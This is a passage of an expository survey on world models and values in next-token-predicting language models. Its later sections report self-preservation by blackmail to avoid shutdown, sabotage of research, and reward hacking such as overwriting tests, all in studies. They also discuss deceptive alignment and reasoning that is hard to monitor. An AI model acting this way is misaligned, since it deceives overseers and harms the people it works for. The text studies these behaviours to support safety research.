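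Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The state is the number of discs in each column. A model with no information about the board could give every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, more than 99% of possible boards have no full column, and on those boards every move the model predicts is legal. If the players also choose columns uniformly at random, its probabilities on those boards are exactly right.

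Checking longer sequences of moves helps distinguish two boards only if one checks the right sequences. For one pair of boards in the paper, a sequence of four moves is enough to tell them apart, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from hidden machines with three to five states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Because they had built the machines, they could calculate the correct belief state after every sequence. They used linear regression to look for those belief states in the transformers' activations, the numbers a transformer computes internally.

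For one machine, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The regression recovered a close copy of this fractal from the activations, and the copy became sharper during training. The copy still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

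A second machine writes two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two are equal. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between the model's representations matched the distances between beliefs closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31). So the model represented some histories differently even though they give the same probabilities for the next token.

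The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining activations from all the model's layers. The last layer had lost some of the distinctions, which makes sense because it is used only to predict the next token.

These results support the theory only for very small worlds. A board game or a natural language has far more states than a model has internal dimensions, so a model would have to compress its beliefs about either one, and the theory doesn't yet predict what information it would drop. Shai and colleagues also showed that the beliefs are present in the model, but not that the model uses them to predict.

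### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues had earlier tested whether a model uses its representation of a larger world. They trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model received only a symbol for each square played, with no information about the rules or which squares are next to each other.

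After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain the model's accuracy.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A linear probe's error rate never fell below 20%.

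Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds, and a powerful enough probe may compute the board itself from a record of the moves. To test whether the model uses the information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, then let the model finish its calculation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, not on the real one. Some of the edited boards can't arise in any real game, so the model can't have learned the right answers for them from similar games.

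*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the second doubt by showing that a linear probe can read the board if it is trained to classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Because the players alternate, converting "mine" to "black" requires combining the state of each square with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's moves by adding a vector to its activations.

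Later work has mostly confirmed these findings and made them more precise:

- Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models and found that they represented the board in similar ways.
- *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several sets of rules at once. A probe fitted to the classic rules could also edit boards under a variant about as well as the variant's own probe.
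- *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that a probe can guess much of the board from who last played on each square, without computing any flips. The right comparison is therefore with the best guess that ignores flips, and only the accuracy above that level is evidence that the model computes them. By this standard, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probe looks for "mine" and "yours".

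### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, as the world to be modeled. They trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route listed the origin and destination, followed by directions such as north or east. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

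The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not trained on. To see whether it also had a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues added two tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them. They also forced the models to make detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones.

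| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered streets | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

With a detour rate of only 1%, the first model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and about a third of routes that long would contain at least one detour. So nearly every detour seems to have made the route invalid.

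The distinction score is low partly because of the data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts that as an error. The data doesn't explain the compression score, because the shortest way on from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

The random-walk model did far better. With half of its turns replaced, 97% of its routes were still valid. But it failed the compression test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. To check whether ordinary mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

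The same tests on Othello gave a similar contrast. A model trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board. Strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, just as efficient taxi drivers take only a small share of the possible routes. A model trained on strong players' games can therefore predict their moves well even if its representation of the game is wrong for all other positions, and measuring its loss on more games of the same kind won't reveal those errors.

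General language models showed the same gap in 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about how three people are seated. But when two lists of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a model learns from the movements of planets. Kepler could predict these movements by treating orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also applies to many other problems.

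The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

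They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the right law every time.

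That comparison is partly unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a list of positions contains very little information about it. Even a perfect Newtonian physicist would struggle to calculate the size of the force from these data. This objection doesn't explain the model's poor force predictions in our own solar system, where it had examples for those planets.

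Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test. If a model has learned a world's states, it should use them when it learns something new from a few examples. For Othello, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games, and checked how the models labelled the rest. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.624 for giving different boards different labels, while one with no pretraining scored 0.843.

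Pretraining had taught the model to treat boards with the same legal moves as similar. Models fine-tuned to write out the whole board often got it wrong, but the boards they wrote still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This is compatible with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, because a model can have a representation of the board that is usable for predicting moves and still not rely on it when learning a new task.

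### Two ways to predict an orbit

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the 2025 study divided space into tokens. The study split each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and each bin began as an unrelated symbol, so the model had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. A linear map from its tokens to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A model that represented distance so poorly could hardly learn a law that depends on it.

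Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates instead. Small errors built up until the predicted planets flew off or fell into the sun, but adding noise to the input during training fixed this, and the models predicted orbits well. What the models represented depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
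|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, a model has little choice but to work out the acceleration, because for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. That model was less Newtonian but made fewer errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

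This reply shows that transformers can represent forces, but only after researchers who already knew Newton's law limited the input to suit it. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler setting, with one time step and a fixed sun, and looked for forces with linear probes instead of retesting how well the model learns new tasks.

Both studies are consistent with the mathematics of optimal prediction. If the sun's mass is fixed, a planet's position and velocity can be calculated from its elliptical orbit and its place and direction of travel on that orbit, and vice versa. An optimal predictor needs this information but can store it in either form, so low loss gives no reason to expect the form a scientist would find most useful.

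### A route the model doesn't learn to find

Sometimes the best predictor would have to represent the relevant structure, but training doesn't produce that predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a simple map. Several arms lead out from a central point, and each arm is a chain of numbered points. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

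Only the first step is difficult, because the model must work out which arm leads to the goal. It could do this by tracing the path back from the goal. But during pretraining the model is always given the correct text so far, so once it has the first point of the right arm, it can find each later point by looking up the only connection that leads onward.

Suppose there are five arms of four points each. A model that guesses the first point and looks up the other three gets 80% of the tokens right in training, with an average loss of (ln 5)/4, or 0.40 nats. When it has to write the whole path itself, it reaches the goal only 20% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this kind of failure in transformers and in Mamba, a different type of network.

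A model can reach the minimum loss of zero on this task only by finding the right arm, so the objective favours planning. But once the model has learned the shortcut of solving the later steps by lookup, those steps no longer give it the signal it needs to learn how to trace a path, and it has to learn the whole search from its errors on one token.

Changing what the model predicts can remove the shortcut. A model trained to write the path backwards from the goal learns the task, because each step is an easy lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also had some success training models to predict the whole path at once, without the correct earlier steps in the input.

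Other methods train a model to predict something besides the next token. The Belief State Transformer, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads text from both ends and learns to predict the token that follows a beginning and the token that precedes an ending. It solved such path-finding tasks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which encourages it to compress earlier tokens into a state that it can update.

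Shai and colleagues note that optimal prediction of several tokens requires the same belief states as optimal prediction of one. A perfect model would therefore represent the same states under either objective, but the choice of objective affects how easily a model learns them.

### Predicting what an action will do

Ordinary text seldom records what would have happened if someone had acted differently. An agent acting in a computer environment produces such records constantly, because each action leads to an observation that the agent can try to predict. Researchers call this next-state prediction.

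In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can simulate five text-based environments. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent does household tasks by typing commands such as "go to sidetable 1", and the environment replies with what the agent finds there. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with log loss on tens of thousands of such exchanges and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the environment's reply exactly. For comparison, the table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only three examples in its prompt.

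| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model received a full description of the starting state, so it had to track changes but didn't have to guess what was in a closed drawer. In TextWorld, the model received no such description, and a correct reply could fail the test because of its wording.

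A second test suggests that many of the TextWorld misses were harmless. Agents completed tasks inside the model's simulation, and Li and colleagues then replayed their actions in the real environment. The replays succeeded on average 92% as often as agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. If 30% of replies had contained errors that mattered, few ten-step plans would have worked. In WebShop the ratio was only 67%, mainly because the model couldn't predict search results. When they started a simulation from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

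As with the taxi routes, the training data had to cover more than skilled behaviour. A SciWorld model trained only on GPT-4o's actions was a poor simulator for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose replays succeeded 49% as often as its real attempts. Training on the actions of four agents raised that figure to 81%, although neither training set included GPT-4o-mini's actions.

### Next-state prediction as a reward

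*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) turns the same kind of prediction into a reward. The agent first acts in an environment, and the researchers store each action with its result. During training, the model reads a situation and an action, reasons, and writes a prediction of the result. A separate embedding model converts the prediction and the real result into vectors, which lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. The reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise.

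The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the models completed after training. In the two rows with a judge, the judge was a much larger language model that compared the prediction with the result.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
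| Next states, log loss | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Next states, judge with partial credit | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| Next states, judge with right or wrong | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Next states, embedding reward | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Embedding reward, then reward for completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The embedding reward improved the agents even though it didn't measure whether they completed tasks. A control that rewarded only correct formatting scored 15.1 on ALFWorld and 32.2 on τ²-Bench, so formatting practice explains little of the gain. The share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench also fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

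Training on the same results with log loss made both agents worse. It also lowered the ALFWorld model's score on a general knowledge test by 10 points, compared with 2 for the embedding reward. Log loss requires the exact wording, and the training text contained no reasoning, which may have damaged the models' ability to reason before acting. However, Li and colleagues found that learning next states with log loss helped agents in ALFWorld and SciWorld when it was followed by training on examples of good actions and then reinforcement learning.

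*Reinforcement World Model Learning* describes its reward as less open to hacking than a judge. Its evidence is that task scores were lower with a judge and that the judge rewarded some bad responses. But a judge that makes random mistakes would also lower the scores. The paper also recommends all-or-nothing rewards on the grounds that they are harder to hack, but on τ²-Bench the judge that gave partial credit did better. A direct test would count how often each reward accepts a wrong prediction as training goes on, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for rubrics.

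The embedding reward tolerates differences in wording, but it may also tolerate small errors about the state. "On the sidetable you see a mug and a tomato" and "On the sidetable you see a mug and a potato" are probably close together as vectors, but an agent looking for a tomato needs to tell them apart.

In this method the agent at least can't raise its score by acting predictably, because the researchers collect the actions before applying the reward. *WMLLM* (2026) takes a riskier approach. Its agent proposes a solution to an optimisation problem and predicts the result, and the prediction error becomes part of the learning signal. This could teach the agent to understand its problem, but it could also favour proposals whose results are easy to predict, so the reward for good solutions has to outweigh that incentive.

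### What a lower loss is evidence for

Loss is good evidence of a world model when we can calculate how well a predictor could do without one. For the machine that writes 0, 1 and a random digit, no predictor that uses only the last digit can get below 0.637 nats, so a lower loss proves that the model uses earlier digits too. *How High Is 0.6?* applies the same reasoning to probes when it compares them with the best guess about an Othello board that can be made without accounting for flips.

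Nobody can calculate that limit for ordinary text, and the entropy is unknown too. A new model whose loss is 0.01 nats lower has learned something about the text that its predecessor didn't, but that could as easily be the layout of web pages as the motives of characters in novels. Better results on reasoning tests after training with a prediction reward don't settle the question either, because the training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had.

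A model's loss on words that can be predicted only by tracking the state of the world in the text is more informative than its average loss. For example, two short stories can use the same words, with Anna moving her keys from the drawer to her coat in one and from her coat to the drawer in the other. If a model gives "coat" a higher probability as the final location in the first story and "drawer" in the second, and does so for many objects and longer stories, word frequencies can't explain the result. Failing this test would hardly change the model's average loss over a large corpus.

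This kind of evidence applies to the situations the test covers. A developer who wants a model to handle detours has to test it on detours, and has to test separately whether it can learn new tasks from its knowledge of the world. Editing the model's representation, as in the Othello experiments, can then show whether the model uses the state or only stores it.

Whether these results show "understanding" depends on what the word means. After the Othello experiments, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that language models build world models and connected this to a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the experiments show a representation of the board that plays a part in prediction. If "understanding" means only having such a representation, Othello-GPT understands Othello boards. A broader definition might also require being able to explain the game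 or work out the rules of a new one, and neither the experiments nor a low loss on Othello games provides evidence of that.

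## Predicting human values is not the same as holding them

A model that has worked out the state of an Othello board can suggest good moves for either player. Similarly, the knowledge of people that helps someone comfort a friend also helps a swindler. Critics of prediction rewards therefore argue that rewarding prediction does not train a model to be good, even if the reward is hard to game.

### Why the score is neutral

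Suppose that in some corpus the words "The stray dog followed her home, so she" continue with "fed it" 70% of the time and "kicked it" 30% of the time. The best predictor gives the two endings exactly those probabilities and has an expected log loss of 0.611. If the percentages are reversed in a second corpus, so that the cruel ending is more common, the best predictor swaps its probabilities and its loss is again 0.611. Training can reduce only the predictor's divergence from the data, which is zero in both cases.

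A predictor biased towards kindness would have a higher loss. If it gave "fed it" a probability of 99% in the first corpus, its expected loss would be 1.389, and training would raise the probability of "kicked it" to 30%. An exact-match reward doesn't teach kindness either, since it favours the more common ending, which is kind in the first corpus and cruel in the second.

The objection applies to the scoring rule, but developers always apply the rule to particular text. If considerate people write all the reference answers, training will make considerate answers more probable. The values then come from the people who wrote and chose the answers, and training with log loss would have reproduced the opposite values just as accurately.

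### Knowing, speaking and acting

Someone who says that a model has "learned human values" might mean different things. They might mean that it can predict what people value, for example by picking which of two apologies a hurt friend would accept. They might mean that it can write as someone who cares about the friend would, giving the better apology when the context calls for one. Or they might mean that it acts on those values. For example, while running someone's email account, it doesn't use a private message against them, even when that would help it finish its task.

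Next-token prediction directly tests whether a model knows what people value. It also trains the model to write like someone who holds those values, but it trains the model just as thoroughly to write like cruel authors. It hardly tests whether the model would act on those values, because ordinary text contains few records of an AI system with real tools and a reason to misuse them.

In experiments at Anthropic, a model's behavior changed while its knowledge of right and wrong stayed the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes putting Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research. It did so significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, because the change of name moved it away from the character that its safety training had shaped. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers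 about its values depending on whether it was asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think".

### Simulators, predictors and machines without goals

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a base model to a physics engine. A physics engine applies the same laws to any scene, and a base model applies what it has learned about text to any document. The document may include a scheming courtier, but in janus's view the plans belong to the character and the model has none. A good enough predictor could portray characters with any goals.

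Some later research fits this picture. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast with Evans, Evans's leading explanation is that fine-tuning sometimes changes which character the model takes itself to be playing. He also guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through such characters.

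However, a character with access to a computer can do real damage, whether or not we attribute its goals to the underlying model. The distinction between model and character also weakens once training adjusts the weights according to what one character achieves, because training then no longer requires the model to be able to play other characters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. So next-token prediction doesn't limit a model to human intelligence or require it to think as people do. If Yudkowsky is right, a model's fluent moral language is only weak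 evidence that it has anything like human motives.

This argument is correct about a perfect predictor, but training doesn't come close to producing one. Yudkowsky accepts, for example, that a GPT won't learn to factor large numbers. For ordinary text, the most efficient way to predict people may be to use the concepts that people use. The insecure-code experiment is some evidence for this. Bad code, bad medical advice and praise of Hitler have little in common except that people disapprove of them, so the model probably had a general concept of bad character that linked them.

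Because predicting results differs from pursuing them, Nadav Brandes wants developers to stay with "pure language modelling". This allows light reinforcement learning from human feedback but excludes what Brandes calls open-ended reinforcement learning, in which models earn rewards for solving hard problems. Such rewards encourage a model to plan ahead and to write whatever chain of thought leads to success, even if that chain of thought misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A pure language model only picks a next token that is likely for the character it is portraying, so its training doesn't encourage it to develop a secret language for sending messages to itself.

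By this reasoning, prediction rewards are among the riskier kinds. RLP, for example, rewards a thought only for the prediction that follows it, so a misleading thought would get the same reward as an honest one if it helped the prediction as much.

A machine-learning researcher who debated the question with Brandes online thinks open-ended reinforcement learning can make models safer. In the researcher's example, a large model learns to do modular arithmetic in a single step, while a small one learns through reinforcement learning to write out its steps. If both are equally accurate, people can oversee the small one more easily, because it needs the written steps to reach the answer and people can read them. Brandes replies that simpler methods such as prompting also produce written steps. Brandes agrees that systems built this way would be much weaker and sees that as an advantage, but expects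 competition to push companies away from building them.

That pressure is the most serious problem for Brandes's proposal. But the case for readable reasoning has also weakened. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

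Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would remove the characters too. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that develops explanations of its data and uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It would treat a sentence on a web page as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as something to imitate. It could also guard other systems by estimating, before an AI agent acts, the probability that the action would cause harm. A program would block the action if that probability was too high.

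Such a guard still depends on somebody's definition of harm. Suppose an agent proposes to publish an employee's medical records because they prove a fraud. A perfect forecaster could give the probability of every consequence, but it couldn't determine how much the employee's privacy matters compared with the fraud. Bengio's design would keep goals out of the forecaster, but people could still build an agent around it by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve some goal and then carrying out that action.

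### The claim that every predictor contains a reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward function, which developers could use in place of a reward model trained on human preferences. This claim seems to contradict the values objection.

Their argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the usual task of finding behaviour that earns a given reward. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For instance, if a driver always takes the slow coast road, one might infer that the driver values the view.

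Researchers had already linked this idea to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes pretraining as imitation of recorded behaviour. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues extracted rewards while fine-tuning models on demonstrations. Li and colleagues argue that the reward is available without further training.

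For each possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each one by the total. Li and colleagues show that a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for exactly the numbers that minimise log loss, so a trained model's logits already solve the problem. In the simplest case, the resulting reward is:

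reward for a token = log probability of the token + V(text before it) − V(text including it)

Here V is the logarithm of the total of the exponentials at that point in the text. When the rewards for a whole response are added up, every V cancels except the first, which depends only on the prompt:

reward for a response = log probability of the response + V(prompt)

If two responses answer the same prompt, the model was therefore always more likely to write the one with the higher reward. In the first corpus about the stray dog, the reward for "fed it" is 0.85 higher than the reward for "kicked it", and in the second corpus it is 0.85 lower. The usual formula for converting rewards into preferences turns the first difference into a 70% preference for feeding the dog, which is how often that ending occurs in the first corpus.

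The rewards for single tokens mean even less. Adding 5 to every logit at one position changes none of the probabilities, so the loss stays the same. But it raises the reward for the token at that position by 5 and lowers the reward for the previous token by 5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, many rewards explain the same behaviour, and conclude that even complete knowledge of how the writers behave would not be enough to recover the true reward.

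*LC-ERD* (2026) nevertheless claims that the reward is unique, because its method selects the smallest reward that fits the data. That rule does select a single reward, but it gives us no reason to think the writers were pursuing that reward.

### What the hidden reward achieves

Li and colleagues also prove upper limits on a model's total error. When a model imitates an expert, small errors can build up, and the limit grows with the square of the response's length. After reinforcement learning with the hidden reward, the limit grows only in proportion to the length. These limits don't guarantee an improvement in any particular case. The proof also assumes that the text comes from an expert who pursues one true reward almost optimally, whereas web text comes from millions of people who want different things.

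The theory assumes that the expert also receives an entropy bonus, which rewards variety. The formula for the whole response implies that if the model gets the same bonus during reinforcement learning, its best strategy is to keep the probabilities it started with, so the training changes nothing. Without the bonus, its best strategy is always to write the single most probable response. The same is true when a model is rewarded for its own confidence, although here a frozen copy computes the reward.

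This can help when the most common answer is right. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own hidden reward, and its average on five maths tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In their example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. Part of the gain may therefore have come from less rambling, and maths tests don't measure a model's values anyway.

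The evidence about preferences comes from testing whether a reward can identify the better of two responses. The hidden reward was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained for the purpose and 64.6% for the best alternative that needed no training. On the hardest pairs, the hidden reward was right 49.4% of the time, which is about chance.

But Li and colleagues took this reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained as an assistant, partly on preference data. So the test can't show that next-token prediction alone produces a reward that agrees with people.

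Another of their experiments helps show whose values the reward reflects. They gave the model instructions suited to one of four fields and measured how often its judgments matched each field's preferences. With the academic instructions, it agreed with academic preferences 76.9% of the time and with entertainment preferences 52.6% of the time. With the entertainment instructions, the figures were 30.4% and 72.1%, so it usually chose the response that academics didn't prefer.

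The model clearly had information about both sets of preferences, and the instructions determined which set it rewarded. Without such instructions, the reward reflects what is common in the training text, so it gives more weight to people who write a lot and to sources developers include. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reinforce its own biases this way, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or a system of rules.

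### How the predicted text shapes conduct

Log loss trains a model to imitate whatever is in its training text, so changing the text should change the model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI. The models misbehaved notably more when the text included extra documents about misbehaving AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

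In a related 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set described a fictional Claude that often cheats to get rewards, and the other described a Claude that never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. They then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other and tested them on tasks with an incentive to cheat. The table shows the results for the two most capable models.

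| Model and behaviour | No documents | Claude cheats | Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Even the documents about an honest Claude made the models reason about reward more often. Some described doing what the user wants as the best way to earn a high reward, so the models learned to connect the two.

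Hu and colleagues needed a lot of text, 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other, and most of the effect faded after realistic assistant training. For example, the Haiku model trained on documents about a cheating Claude had tried to overwrite the tests for its programs in 0.09% of cases, but the models stopped doing this after assistant training. In one experiment, though, the documents had a delayed effect. Some models showed very little focus on reward after assistant training, and the researchers then trained them in an environment that rewarded cheating. Those that had earlier been trained on documents about a cheating Claude became substantially more focused on reward than the others.

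Kutasov and colleagues used documents to fix a problem in released models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the safety training hadn't covered situations where the model uses tools, rather than that later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. In those situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in science fiction might.

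On this account, the blackmail was partly a good prediction of what an AI in a story would do, so the obvious remedy is to change what the model expects. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

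Chat transcripts also helped, but their content mattered more than their resemblance to the test. About 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations similar to the test lowered the average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%. Transcripts in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice were equally effective with one twenty-eighth of the text. Without a final rewrite by Claude to make the advice fit the constitution better, these transcripts gave a rate of 19%.

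A smaller experiment isolates the effect of explanations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes how a team led by Chloe Li trained two identical models on different documents, then gave both the same fine-tuning on which cheeses to prefer. One model's documents explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the other's by affordability. After fine-tuning, the first model leaned towards pro-American policy positions, and the second towards affordable art and fashion. The team also used the method on an AI agent facing shutdown, and Qwen3-32B's average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7%. They haven't tested whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning.

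Kutasov and colleagues started reinforcement learning from four versions of a small Claude model, and the versions trained on text about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

Lindsey is more pessimistic about such training, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar scenarios much more often than later models did. The team's better methods also worked on tests unlike the training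 data, but even varied tests cover only a few of the situations a model will meet.

### Could a predictor have goals of its own?

In all of these experiments, the text changed what the model was inclined to do. A model could also score well for reasons unrelated to the text. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignored the coin.

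In the most worrying version of this, called deceptive alignment, a model acquires a long-term goal, understands that it is in training, and predicts accurately so that training won't change the goal. It stops cooperating later, when good predictions no longer serve the goal. Until then its predictions could be identical to those of an honest model, so researchers couldn't tell the two apart by their loss.

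In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think this is less likely for a predictor than for a model trained to satisfy people. They assume that training favours the simpler of two solutions that score equally well. Any good predictor needs a detailed model of the world, so the comparison depends on how much must be added to that knowledge to score well.

"Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated goal even for a system that knows everything about the world. A model with a simple selfish goal could avoid that complexity by working out what its trainers wanted to see whenever necessary, so a deceptive model might be simpler than one that held the complicated goal. But "give a high probability to the next token" is already about as simple as any selfish goal, so a deceptive model would be little or no simpler than one that held this goal.

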